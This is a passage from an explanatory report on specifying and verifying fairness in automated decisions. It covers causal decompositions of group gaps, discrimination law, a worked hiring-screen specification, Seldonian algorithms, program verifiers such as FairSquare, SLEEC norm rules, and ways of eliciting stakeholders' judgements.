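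Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, ask the author to mark variables in the diagram as resolving variables or proxies. A resolving variable is one that group membership influences in a way the author accepts. A decision shows "unresolved discrimination" if some chain of arrows runs from group membership to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. If the author marks department as resolving, the route through department no longer counts as unresolved discrimination, but the direct arrow still does. A proxy variable, such as a person's name or the language they speak at home, is one that the author thinks should not affect the decision.

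Marking resolving variables and marking proxies imply opposite defaults. Under what Kilbertus and colleagues call the skeptic viewpoint, every route is suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it, while under the benevolent viewpoint every route is acceptable unless it passes through a proxy. An author should state the default, because it decides the status of every unmarked variable.

If there are no resolving variables, group membership must not influence the decision by any route, which resembles statistical parity. If the true outcome is the only resolving variable, the criterion resembles equalised odds. These causal criteria differ from the statistical ones because group membership can be associated with a decision without causing it.

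Kilbertus and colleagues also use diagrams to explain two situations that Hardt and colleagues constructed, which have identical statistics but seem to differ in fairness. In one diagram, the most accurate predictor uses only a feature that the author may mark as resolving. In the other, it also uses group membership directly. Even after the author marks the resolving variables, the shared statistics do not show which diagram applies.

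Removing an unacceptable influence can require more data about people. Suppose each unit of a proxy P raises a test score X by 2 points. Deleting P from the model's inputs leaves its influence in X, so the engineer has to keep P and use X − 2P instead. Separating the acceptable part of a feature from the rest may likewise require data on each person's group. Without that data, the engineer has to discard the whole feature.

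### One diagram under two value assumptions

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) uses a simplified Berkeley admissions example with two departments to show that an overall gap reveals little about its causes. In one version, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science, and the university admits 80% of science applicants and 10% of arts applicants regardless of gender. It therefore admits 59% of men and 45% of women. In another version, the university ignores department and admits 24% of men and 10% of women. The gap is 14 percentage points in both versions. Admission rates for each department distinguish the two, but they do not determine whether a gap that arises through applicants' choice of department is acceptable.

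A mixed case shows what follows from that judgement. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, in the same proportions as before, and the university admits them at these rates:

| | Arts | Science | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10% of 500 | 60% of 500 | 350 |
| Men | 14% of 300 | 64% of 700 | 490 |

If the university admitted women at the men's rates but the women kept their own choice of department, it would admit 390 women. Four points of the gap therefore come directly from gender. If the women also chose departments as the men do, it would admit 490, so the other 10 points come through choice of department.

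A specification that allows the route through department requires equal admission rates within each department. The university can comply by admitting women at the men's rates, which leaves an overall gap of 10 points. A specification that rules out that route requires the university to close the whole gap. It could do so by, for example, admitting 24% of women in arts and 74% in science, but these rates are 10 points above the men's in each department and so violate the first specification.

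The university could satisfy both constraints by admitting 42% of applicants to each department. This would keep the total at 840 but move 244 places from science to arts. Neither constraint includes the number of places in each department, so an engineer who is allowed to adjust only the admissions model would never find this option.

These calculations measure path-specific effects. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) explains that they divide the influence of group membership among separate chains of arrows, so that an author can judge each one. This allows finer distinctions than marking variables. If some women avoid science because they prefer the arts and others because a teacher discouraged them, an author can accept the first chain and reject the second, although both pass through department. Kilbertus and colleagues consider judging every path tedious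 and expect marked variables to cover most cases.

### The business-necessity set

Plečko and Bareinboim reduce the work by sorting all variables into four categories: the protected attribute, the outcome, the mediators and the confounders. Mediators, such as education, are variables that group membership may influence. Confounders, such as age, are associated with group membership but not caused by it. Whoever specifies the constraint then lists the categories through which a group difference is allowed to pass. This list is called the business-necessity set, after a term in American discrimination law.

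Any gap between two groups then divides into three parts. Write Y(a, b) for the decision a person would receive if they counted as a member of group a on the direct arrow while their mediators took the values they would have in group b. With m for men and f for women:

direct = E[Y(m, f) | women] − E[Y(f, f) | women]

indirect = E[Y(m, m) | women] − E[Y(m, f) | women]

spurious = E[Y(m, m) | men] − E[Y(m, m) | women]

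Adding the three lines cancels the middle terms and leaves the observed gap between men and women. In the mixed case above, the parts are 4, 10 and 0 points. The split between direct and indirect can depend on which change comes first, so Plečko and Bareinboim average the two orders. They always treat a direct effect as evidence of discrimination. They treat an indirect effect as evidence unless the mediators are in the set, and a spurious effect as evidence unless the confounders are in the set.

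In 2018 data on US government employees, men earned an average of $14,000 a year more than women. Plečko and Bareinboim estimate a direct effect of $9,980 and an indirect effect of $5,126 through family status, education and work. The spurious effect, through age, race and nationality, was smaller. If the mediators and confounders are both in the set of acceptable causes, only the direct effect counts against the employer. But the direct effect includes any difference that the listed variables don't explain, so an unrecorded difference in experience would look as if employers had responded to gender itself.

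Separating the parts can also reveal problems in a system with no overall gap. In another of their examples, a company hires accountants by test score. Women score higher than men of the same age, and older candidates score higher than younger ones, but the women who apply are younger because women tend to leave the profession early. Women's 14-point advantage from test performance cancels their 14-point disadvantage from age, so the company satisfies statistical parity. This may be acceptable if the women left for careers they preferred, but unfair if bad treatment drove them out.

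The four boxes can be too coarse. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a judge who allows a risk tool to use age, prior offences and the degree of the charge, but not gender or juvenile offences. Age and gender are both confounders, so the set has to list individual variables. *PopResume* (2026), which tests language models that screen résumés, similarly separates mediators that serve a business need from those that allow redlining, which is exclusion through a stand-in for group membership.

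An acceptable route may also need a limit on how much group difference it carries. Suppose everyone in one group has a 51% chance of repaying a loan and everyone in another has a 49% chance. A lender with a cut-off of 50% approves the whole first group and nobody in the second. *Mind the Gap* (2024), also by Plečko and Bareinboim, distinguishes weak from strong business necessity. Weak necessity lets the route create no more difference in the decision than it does in the outcome, which is 2 percentage points here. Strong necessity allows the cut-off to widen that difference. A statement that repayment risk may count doesn't specify which of the two is acceptable.

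The set of acceptable causes also affects the choice of statistical criterion. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2023) places statistical parity and predictive parity on a single spectrum. If no causal route is acceptable, whoever writes the constraint has reason to require statistical parity. If every route is acceptable, they have reason to require predictive parity. The two criteria still conflict arithmetically, but the choice between them now depends on judgments about particular causes.

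*Causal Bias Detection in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Plečko, 2026) extends the decomposition to language models. An ordinary risk tool takes people's education and income from records, while a language model asked to describe someone also generates these details, so bias can enter at each step. Plečko gave ten open-weight models the race, sex and age of people from an American survey and had the models write short stories about them that mentioned education, income and marijuana use. A second model extracted the answers. The direct effect of belonging to a minority was a 3.8-point decrease in monthly marijuana use in the survey, but a 4.3-point increase in the stories by Google's Gemma 3 27B. Across three datasets, the models reversed between 7% and 44% of the effects that disadvantaged the protected group in reality. The method still relies on people to draw the diagram.

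### Assumptions that the law supplies

Discrimination law already contains judgements about acceptable causes. Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids disparate treatment, in which an employer treats people differently because of race, sex or certain other characteristics. It also covers disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disadvantages one group.

A disparate-impact case has up to three stages, and in the first the plaintiff shows a disparity. A common rule of thumb is that a selection rate below four-fifths of the other group's indicates a disparity. Berkeley's admissions, which fell under a different law, show how much the result can depend on whether rates are compared overall or by department. Women's overall admission rate in the six departments was 68% of men's, but it was at least 86% of men's in each department.

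The employer can then defend the practice as "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) describes a long dispute over the scope of this defence. On a broad reading, anything that raises profits can count as a necessity, while on a narrow one, a practice is not necessary if the firm could give it up at modest cost and still thrive. An author who copies the phrase "business necessity" into a specification therefore has to choose a reading.

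At the last stage, the plaintiff can still win by proposing an alternative that serves the employer's interests with less disparity. A business-necessity set has no equivalent step, since it allows a causal route without any test of what would be lost by removing it. *Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Offs* (2024) estimates how much accuracy a model loses when an engineer removes each route, and compares that loss with the gain in fairness. In its real-world datasets, removing a route almost always reduced accuracy, but a route that contributes much of the disparity and little accuracy is an obvious place to look for an alternative.

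The federal government has since turned against disparate-impact liability. On 23 April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop enforcing it and to remove it from their regulations (Executive Order 14281). The Justice Department issued a rule removing it from its own regulations in December 2025, and in June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the employment regulator's guidelines on disparate impact were unconstitutional. These actions did not repeal Title VII or overturn the court decisions that interpret it, and employees can still sue. An author who cites American law should give the date and say whether the assumption rests on the statute or on an agency's policy.

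The remedy can also create a legal problem. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), a city had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because it feared a disparate-impact claim, and the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of those who had passed. An employer whose model uses each applicant's race to cancel an unacceptable influence might face a similar objection.

EU law distinguishes between direct and indirect discrimination. A neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful indirect discrimination unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In 1986, the EU's Court of Justice applied this test to Bilka, a German department store that had excluded many part-time workers, most of them women, from its pension scheme. Bilka had to show that the exclusion was necessary to meet a real business need. Direct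 discrimination is harder to justify, even with accurate statistics. In 2011, the same court struck down an exemption that had let insurers charge men and women different premiums on actuarial grounds.

For each acceptable variable, this test requires the author to state the aim, explain how the variable serves it, and consider whether something less harmful would do.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending, to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to reduce them. The Act does not prescribe a fairness criterion or list acceptable causes of a group difference. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC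 have been drafting a standard on managing bias to support the Act. A developer who follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers, but would still need to justify using a particular variable under discrimination law.

Ramadan and colleagues also point out that auditing for discrimination requires data on characteristics such as ethnicity, which EU data-protection law prohibits organisations from processing in most cases. The AI Act makes a narrow exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems, subject to safeguards.

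### Disputed diagrams

All of these methods assume that the diagram is right. *Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways it can be disputed. A diagram may omit a common cause. For example, if earlier training in mathematics affects both the choice of department and the chance of admission, comparing men and women within departments no longer isolates the direct effect of gender. People may also disagree about which arrows exist. Better data or expert knowledge can sometimes settle these points, but not whether education is a legitimate qualification or a sign of accumulated disadvantage, because that disagreement is moral.

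Software that infers causal diagrams from data does not settle the dispute. Zanna and colleagues applied three such procedures to the same features of a standard income dataset. Some of the resulting diagrams showed routes relevant to fairness that were absent or unresolved in others. An auditor who saw only a diagram without a route from sex to income might report that sex has no effect on income, although another procedure would have drawn that route from the same data.

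Their remedy is a "Causal Card", a document that accompanies a fairness claim and records the diagram, its assumptions and omissions, and whether the finding holds under other defensible diagrams. An institution should act on the claim only as far as the evidence supports it. In the admissions example, the card's author could report that 4 points of the gap are direct if no hidden factor affects admission, and state how strong such a factor would have to be to explain those points.

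*FairPFN* (2025) presents a model that aims to remove the causal influence of a protected attribute without requiring the user to supply a causal diagram. This may help an author who rejects every causal path, but not one who accepts some, because the model does not yet remove effects along chosen paths only. Its developers list this as future work, and someone would still have to choose the paths.

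### Treating race as a cause

An arrow from race to a decision implies that the decision might have changed if the person's race had been different. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) notes that courts and fairness researchers rely on this idea, but that it is hard to make both precise and plausible. Nobody can assign race at random in an experiment, and it is unclear what the comparison involves. A Black defendant who had been white from birth might have had a different family, school and neighbourhood, and might never have come before the court.

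Some philosophers and legal scholars think race is a social position that partly consists of where people live, how the police treat them and which opportunities they have. If so, an analyst cannot hold these things fixed while changing race alone, because they are part of race rather than separate effects of it. Dividing the effect of race into direct and indirect parts then no longer makes sense, since the direct effect would be the effect of something no longer recognisable as race.

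Kilbertus and colleagues respond by intervening on a proxy for race instead of race itself. Researchers can change the name on a résumé and send it to employers, much as the audit study of age changed the details of fictitious applicants. This supports a clear causal claim about how employers react to a name. It doesn't cover earlier disadvantages, such as attending a worse school, and employers may also read a name as a sign of social class.

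An author can often avoid the problem by making a claim about a policy instead, such as "This postcode rule lowers the approval rate of Black applicants by 6 points." A lender can test this claim by dropping the rule and measuring the difference, without taking a view on what it would mean to change someone's race. American disparate-impact law likewise requires a causal link between a defendant's policy and the disparity. The specification must still state whether the lender has an acceptable reason for the rule.

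## Writing the specification so that software and people can check it

An author who has settled the consequences, the justifier, the reliability of the records and the acceptable causes still has to write them down in a form that other people can check. Nguyen, Boufaied and de Souza Santos (2025), in *A Gray Literature Study on Fairness Requirements in AI-enabled Software Engineering*, define a fairness requirement as an explicit, context-dependent and verifiable statement of how a system should treat people equitably. They report that most industry efforts rely on checklists and team discussions instead of such statements. Of the 686 relevant passages they extracted from 65 blog posts, reports and similar documents, 78 concerned what a fairness requirement is and 231 concerned why systems violate one.

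In Ramadan and colleagues' example of a bad requirement, a loan system must treat applicants fairly "regardless of their financial background". A reviewer cannot tell whether "fairly" refers to approval rates or error rates. "Financial background" might include income, which a lender has to consider, or a home address, which can stand in for ethnicity.

### Entries and their labels

An extended specification needs separate entries for the decision and population, the groups, the formula and its tolerance, the consequences, the justifier, trust in the data, the acceptable causes, the goal, the scope and the review date. Each entry also needs someone responsible for it. Separate entries let a critic reject one assumption without rejecting the whole document, and let an engineer see which entry a new finding affects.

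Each entry also needs a label that marks it as a factual claim, a value judgement or a definition. Evidence can refute a factual claim but not a value judgement, which the people responsible for the decision and the people affected by it have to argue about. A definition, such as "fit means passing the practical test", is neither true nor false, but reviewers can check that it is precise, that the code follows it, and that the other entries use the word in the same sense.

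Presenting an assumption as a definition can hide it. If an author defines reoffending as being arrested again, the disputed claim that arrests are a good record of crime looks like a choice of words that nobody has to defend.

### The logical form

Together, the entries support the conclusion that if the factual claims are true, the value judgements are acceptable, and the model satisfies the formula, then using the model serves the goal.

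Verification checks whether model M has property P under stated assumptions D about the data, including data the model has not yet seen. *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2021) writes this as D, M ⊨ P. Validation is also needed to check whether the assumptions are right and whether, together with P, they lead to the goal.

Wing points out that verification can be circular, because engineers are likely to make the same assumptions about unseen data when they verify a model as they made when they built it. She suggests checking D separately with other statistical tools, or starting with a description simple enough to inspect by hand and refining it.

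If an assumption is false, the conditional doesn't establish whether the goal holds, even if the model satisfies the formula. If two assumptions contradict each other, every goal follows from them. Reviewers therefore have to check that each assumption is true or acceptable, and that all of them can hold together.

### A specification for a hiring screen

Deng and Varzi's clause justifies equal false positive rates on the grounds of long-run diversity. It combines a value judgement with an unstated prediction, and it has no tolerance or date.

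Suppose a telecoms company employs 5,000 technicians, of whom 10% are women, and 20% of its technicians leave each year. Each year 3,000 men and 1,000 women apply to replace them, and 40% of each group are fit for the job. A model decides which applicants get an interview. The company could rewrite the clause like this:

| Entry | Text | Kind | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and population | The model forwards an application to interview or rejects it. It covers everyone who applies for a technician's job in 2027. | Definition | Recruiters |
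| Groups | The constraint compares women and men, because few women work in the trade. | Value judgement | Applicants, equality lawyers |
| Formula | The model must forward the same share of fit women and fit men. "Fit" means holding an electrician's licence and passing the practical test. | Definition | Statisticians, engineers |
| Tolerance | The two shares may differ by up to 10 percentage points until the first review. | Value judgement | Applicants, unions |
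| Consequences | A fit applicant who is rejected loses the chance of a job. An unfit applicant gains nothing from an interview and loses little. | Factual claim | Past applicants, recruiters |
| Justifier | Equally fit applicants have an equal claim to an interview. | Value judgement | Managers, unions, applicants |
| Trust in the data | The practical test is equally accurate for women and men. | Factual claim | Occupational psychologists |
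| Acceptable causes | A difference may arise because fewer members of one group hold the licence, but not because of gaps in employment. | Value judgement | Technicians, lawyers |
| Goal | Fit women and men should have similar chances of an interview, and women should make up 20% of technicians by the end of 2031. | Value judgement | Managers, unions |
| Link to the goal | Women will be at least 25% of the people hired and will leave no faster than men. | Factual claim | Personnel department |
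| Scope | Nobody may use the scores for other jobs, promotions or dismissals. | Definition | Internal auditors |
| Review date | 31 December 2027, or earlier if the job or the test changes. | Definition | Anyone |
| Who answers | The head of recruitment answers for the value judgements, the scope and the review, the company's psychologist for the factual claims, and the lead engineer for the other definitions. | Definition | Anyone |

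The formula no longer includes a condition on false positives. According to the consequences entry, an interview makes almost no difference to an unfit applicant, so fairness to applicants requires only equal true positive rates. Evidence that unfit applicants lose a day's pay by attending would be a reason to require equal false positive rates again.

The licence has to be part of the definition of "fit". If the author listed it only as an acceptable cause, and a smaller share of fit women than of fit men held one, the acceptable-causes entry would allow the resulting gap in true positive rates but the formula would forbid it.

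The specification needs a separate entry for the link between the formula and the goal, because equal rates only reproduce the mix of fit applicants. If interviewers also treat the groups alike, women make up 25% of the people hired. If 20% of the men and 20% of the women leave each year, women's share of technicians rises from 10% to 20% in five years. If 40% of the women leave each year and the men's rate stays the same, women's share reaches only 14%, even though the model still satisfies the formula.

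The tolerance should be small enough to protect applicants but large enough to test. Since 400 fit women apply each year, a gap of 10 points means 40 fewer interviews for them, and a gap of 5 points means 20. The company would prefer 5, but it can give the practical test to only 600 women and 600 men a year, chosen at random regardless of the model's decision. This yields about 240 fit people in each group. If the model forwards about 70% of them, a one-sided 95% margin of error for the gap is about 7 points. A measured gap of up to 3 points would therefore show that the model meets a 10-point tolerance, but no result could show that it meets a 5-point one. After three years of testing, the margin would fall to about 4 points, and the company could tighten the tolerance.

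### Seldonian algorithms

An engineer can write such a constraint directly into training with a Seldonian algorithm, a method introduced by Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*. The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user supplies a measure of undesirable behaviour, g, which is zero or less for an acceptable model, and a tolerated probability of failure, δ. For an algorithm a and training data D, the guarantee is:

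Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

For the hiring screen, g is the absolute gap between the two true positive rates minus 0.10, and δ might be 0.05.

The algorithm divides the data into two parts. It uses one part to choose a candidate model that is accurate and likely to pass a safety test, and the other to run the test. The test calculates an upper bound on g at the required confidence level. If the bound is low enough, the algorithm returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

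The choice of bound affects how much data the test needs. Student's t-test treats averages as normally distributed, and Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that rely on such approximations "quasi-Seldonian". Hoeffding's inequality avoids the approximation but gives a wider margin. With 240 fit people in each group, the margin is about 11 points instead of 7, so the algorithm would never return a model for the hiring screen, even if the measured gap were zero.

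Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on the entrance-exam scores and university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students. Standard methods predicted men's grades too high and women's too low. The Seldonian versions kept the average errors for men and women within 0.05 grade points of each other, with about 95% probability. In a second test, the algorithms predicted which students would average above 3.0, under five fairness constraints. The Seldonian algorithms enforced all five reliably with little loss of accuracy, while each of two existing fairness methods violated at least one.

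*Seldonian Toolkit* (Hoag, Kostas and colleagues, 2023) describes software that lets a domain expert build the constraint from blocks such as "positive rate for men". In a demonstration with invented house prices, the algorithm needed about 1,000 data points before it returned a model. That model was less accurate than ordinary linear regression, but linear regression violated the constraint every time.

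The guarantee applies to the algorithm, not to any particular model it returns. Suppose an engineer runs the algorithm on 100 data sets, and it returns "No Solution Found" for 90, an acceptable model for 5 and an unacceptable model for 5. "No Solution Found" counts as acceptable, so the algorithm meets its 95% guarantee even though half of the models it returns are unacceptable.

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) suggests going back to the existing decision procedure when the algorithm finds no solution. The specification should name that fallback and apply the same constraint to it. If human recruiters currently leave a 15-point gap between fit men and fit women, rejecting the new model preserves that gap.

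*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it trains but cannot regulate one that somebody else has trained. A company that buys a finished model can still run a statistical test on fresh data, but it needs another way to repair the model if it fails.

Long-run goals can also become constraints. Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, present a Seldonian algorithm, ELF, that limits harm measured long after a decision. For the hiring screen, the delayed impact I could be 1 if an applicant works as a technician two years after the hiring decision and 0 otherwise. If the company hires 250 of the 1,000 women who apply and 20% of them leave each year, 160 remain after two years. The company could therefore require an average of at least 0.16 among female applicants:

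g = 0.16 − E(I | woman)

ELF estimates a new model's effects from outcomes under the old one. If the old model forwarded a certain kind of applicant half the time and the new one would forward them 80% of the time, ELF gives the outcomes of those the old model forwarded a weight of 1.6. This requires some randomness in the old model's decisions, because the data contain no evidence of how applicants it always rejected would have fared. It also requires that the world has not changed since the company collected the data, which Weber and colleagues admit is a strong assumption when outcomes take years to appear.

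A Seldonian algorithm cannot check the justifier or detect a harm that nobody has written down. Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not give machines a notion of morality or prevent bad behaviour that the user never considered.

### Program verifiers

A Seldonian safety test is statistical, whereas a program verifier tries to prove that a decision program is fair for a mathematical model of the population. *Fairness as a Program Property* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and Drews, 2016) proposed treating fairness like other properties that verifiers prove, such as the absence of divisions by zero. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) presented a tool for this called FairSquare.

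The user gives FairSquare the decision program, a population model and a condition to prove. In one example, a program hires people who attended a top-five college or have enough experience relative to their college's rank. In the population model, members of a minority tend to attend lower-ranked colleges. The condition is that the minority's hiring rate is more than 90% of everyone else's. FairSquare treats each probability as the volume of a region and fills that region with boxes, which gives lower and upper bounds on the ratio between the rates. It keeps adding boxes until both bounds lie on the same side of 90%. It proved this program unfair, although the program never reads ethnicity. After the researchers gave experience five times as much weight, it proved the new version fair.

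FairSquare's main test checked 13 programs that predicted income against three population models each, for a total of 39 problems. FairSquare solved 32 of them, proving the program fair in 21 and unfair in 11. The verdict often depended on the population model. One small decision tree was fair if all personal characteristics were statistically independent, but unfair under both models that allowed correlations. The specification should therefore include the population model as a factual claim for which someone is accountable.

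FairSquare's proofs are stronger than statistical tests because they are never wrong about the model it receives. VeriFair, a later tool described in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration* (2018), accepts a tiny chance of error. Neither guarantee helps if real applicants differ from the modelled ones.

FairSquare's main test required qualified women's rate of favourable decisions to be more than 85% of qualified men's. If 70% of qualified men receive favourable decisions, the women's rate must be less than 10.5 percentage points lower, but if only 30% do, it must be less than 4.5 points lower. The test also sets no limit on favouring women. A specification meant to limit the gap in both directions, in percentage points, needs a different formula.

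### Rules for what a system does

Lawyers and ethicists cannot easily write constraints on probabilities. The SLEEC language, named after social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, lets them write rules in near-English. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, describe how to write such rules for a care robot. Developers list what the robot can detect and do, and stakeholders turn principles such as autonomy into rules about those capabilities. One rule is "when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater".

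Software then checks whether the rules conflict. The robot must call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. It must also call for support when it finds someone on the floor, but if the person does not assent, it must not call during the next four minutes. If a person falls and does not assent, and the smoke alarm sounds a minute later, the robot cannot obey both rules. Shortening the ban to one minute removes the conflict. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) interprets a similar conflict as a trade-off between preventing harm and respecting autonomy and privacy. People have to decide how to resolve the trade-offs that the software reveals.

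Some checkers compare pairs of rules to find conflicts and redundancy. Others examine the whole set and can also detect rules that fail to prevent a listed harm or that block something the system must be able to do.

In *LEGOS-SLEEC*, Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025) tested a tool that checks a whole set of rules together. Eight people took part: two engineers, a doctor, a safety analyst, and one specialist each in ethics, law, philosophy and psychology. They wrote 233 rules, and the tool helped them find 40 problems. They complained that it did not point out typing errors and that its explanations included irrelevant details that made the cause of a conflict hard to find.

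After improving the tool, the researchers compared the old and new versions with four people: a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. Each person used each version to repair one conflict and one set of rules that failed to prevent a harm. All four worked faster with the new version, and the average time fell by 43% for conflicts and 52% for insufficient rules. This is weak evidence because there were only four participants. The paper's text and results table are also inconsistent about who used which version first, and automatic code completion accounts for some of the time saved. The researchers did not measure whether the repaired rules were morally better.

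Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, used a language model to explain conflicts. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology had 25 minutes to repair four faults the researchers had planted. Each group repaired all four with the model's help, but only two without it on a different system. Both groups used the model first, so practice doesn't explain the difference, although tiredness might.

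SLEEC was built for rules about a system's behaviour, not for group statistics. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that the rules specify how a system responds to conditions it meets while running, not its overall objectives. A true positive rate is calculated over many decisions, so no single response to an applicant can satisfy or violate a constraint on it.

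The company could still use SLEEC for the procedures around its constraint. One rule might be "when GapReport and gap > 10 then not ScreenApplication within 30 days", and another "when ApplicationReceived then ScreenApplication within 5 days". A checker would detect that the company cannot obey both when an application arrives just after a report of a gap above 10. Adding "unless gap > 10 then HumanReview within 5 days" to the second rule would resolve that conflict. Other software would have to calculate the gap.

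### A knowledge graph for fairness

None of these tools helps an author choose a criterion. Ramadan and colleagues propose to help with this choice by using two connected knowledge graphs, which are databases of concepts and the relations between them. One would cover general knowledge about fairness and the law, and the other would cover a particular field, such as lending. A component called FairReq would use the graphs to help engineers fill in a template for each requirement, and another, FairCheck, would check the system's design and code.

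For example, a loan system might send applicants with an income above 5,000 to one model and everyone else to another. If the graph lists income as a proxy for age, FairCheck could flag this design before anyone trains a model. These checks would treat the models as black boxes, so engineers would still need statistical tests for error rates. People would also still have to decide what goes into the graph. The 2025 proposal is only a research plan.

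Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, offer open-source software for comparing definitions of fairness. The user lists the people, the resources, relevant attributes such as need, and who receives what. In one example, six people need subsidies of 10, 20 or 30. Giving everyone 30 satisfies equality, which requires equal amounts, and equity, which requires that each person get at least what they need. It violates strict equity, which requires that each person get exactly what they need. The software can be used to identify exactly where the definitions disagree, but the specification's author still has to choose one and defend it.

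### Specifications that pass the checks and still fail

A set of rules can be consistent and still wrong. Read literally, the care robot's rule about falls stops it from calling for help when a person is unconscious, because an unconscious person cannot assent. Unless there is also a fire, this rule conflicts with no other. Software that checks the whole set can catch the mistake only if someone has specified that the robot must be able to help an unconscious person. A hiring rule that rejects everyone with a gap in employment is likewise consistent. People can also remove a conflict by deleting the rule that protected someone.

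Vague entries are also a problem because software checks whichever interpretation the programmer chose. In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026), a robot must open the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is "highly distressed". The rule does not define how much distress is enough. "Unless" also has competing logical readings, so the paper recommends replacing it with explicit if-then-else statements. Their order matters, because a program that acts on the request before checking the exceptions will open the curtains on an undressed user.

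A precise definition can also fail to match the word it defines. One version of FairSquare's test of fairness to "qualified" women defined "qualified" only as being at least 18 years old. A proof of fairness under that definition is correct, but an employer who reads only the summary might think "qualified" means able to do the job.

Specifications often include tolerances without giving reasons for them. Albarghouthi and colleagues used a tolerance of 0.10 for their illustration and 0.15 for their main test without justifying either as a moral limit. Hoag and colleagues' example allows the shares of men and women who receive a positive decision to differ by up to 15 percentage points. If a lender adopted that limit and 10,000 men and 10,000 women applied, one group could receive 1,500 fewer loans than the other. Both papers use these numbers to demonstrate software, but anyone who copies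 them into a real specification makes a value judgement without giving a reason for it.

Developers should set the tolerance before the first test. If they measure a gap of 9 points and then set the tolerance at 10, the model cannot fail the test. The tolerance entry should therefore include the date of the choice, along with the number of people affected and the reason for accepting that number.

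## Having domain experts and affected people check the assumptions

An author working alone can fill in every entry of a specification and still misjudge the harms, the justifier or the tolerance. The hiring specification therefore lists people who can check each entry, such as past applicants for the consequences and occupational psychologists for the practical test. Their contribution depends on how the author questions them.

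In a structured review, people read the written entries one at a time. They accept, reject or amend each one and give a reason, or say that they can't judge it. A past applicant might reject the claim that unfit applicants lose little by attending an interview, because it cost them a day's pay. Each objection concerns a particular entry, so the author knows what to change. However, reviewers may not notice a harm that no entry mentions.

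In a pairwise question, respondents compare two people and choose, for example, which of them deserves the better decision. Respondents can answer without knowing what a false positive rate is, and a statistician can use the answers to estimate how much weight each respondent gives to each feature. Respondents' reasons remain unknown unless the questioner also asks for them.

The author can also show people what two systems would do and ask which they prefer. In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025) asked 800 Americans to make 30 such choices each between AI programs that decide welfare claims. Among those who answered from their own point of view, a 10% shorter wait made up for only about a 2% higher chance of wrongful rejection. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did.

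People can prefer the same system for different reasons. In Baumann and Heitz's test on the Broward County data, a single cut-off wrongly flagged 35% of Black and 21% of white defendants who did not reoffend, while separate cut-offs wrongly flagged 30% of each group. Someone who prefers the separate cut-offs might value equality or might simply want fewer Black defendants wrongly detained. An imaginary rule that wrongly flags 30% of Black and 21% of white defendants could separate these reasons. It is better for white defendants and no worse for Black defendants, so anyone who still prefers 30% for both groups values equality itself.

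For *Negotiating AI fairness*, Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025) interviewed computer scientists and sociologists, and held workshops with members of groups that often face discrimination, such as migrants and women. They regard fairness as something people have to negotiate. For instance, a bank might want a loan system to be impartial, while its clients want the system to consider their personal circumstances. A workshop can expose such a conflict before anyone has chosen a formula, although confident speakers may dominate the discussion.

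### From answers to a formula

Yaghini, Krause and Heidari (2021), in *A Human-in-the-loop Framework*, use pairwise questions to construct a fairness formula. They start from the economic models of equality of opportunity that Heidari and colleagues had applied to machine learning. People who are equally deserving should have the same prospects, whatever their circumstances:

F(u | c, d) = F(u | c′, d), for every level of desert d and any two circumstances c and c′

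Here u is the benefit or harm from the decision, and F is its distribution. Desert serves as the justifier. The condition is stricter than fair equality of chances, which compares only average benefits. The formula leaves open what counts as circumstance, desert and benefit, so the researchers asked people about hypothetical defendants based on the COMPAS data:

1. Five questions asked whether it is ethically acceptable for race, gender, age, the seriousness of the charge and the number of prior offences to affect the decision. The features that a participant rejected became the circumstances.
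2. Another 25 questions each described two defendants, including whether each would in fact reoffend, and asked who deserved a more lenient decision. The two differed in at most two respects, which made them easier to compare.
3. The last 25 questions added the algorithm's prediction for each defendant and asked who would benefit more from the decision they received.

In the second and third parts, participants could answer "clearly" or "possibly", and a clear preference counted for more. To turn the answers into numbers, Yaghini and colleagues assumed that a participant judges a defendant by adding up weighted features. If x₁ and x₂ list the two defendants' features and δ lists the participant's weights, the probability of choosing the first defendant is:

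P(first) = Φ(δ · (x₁ − x₂))

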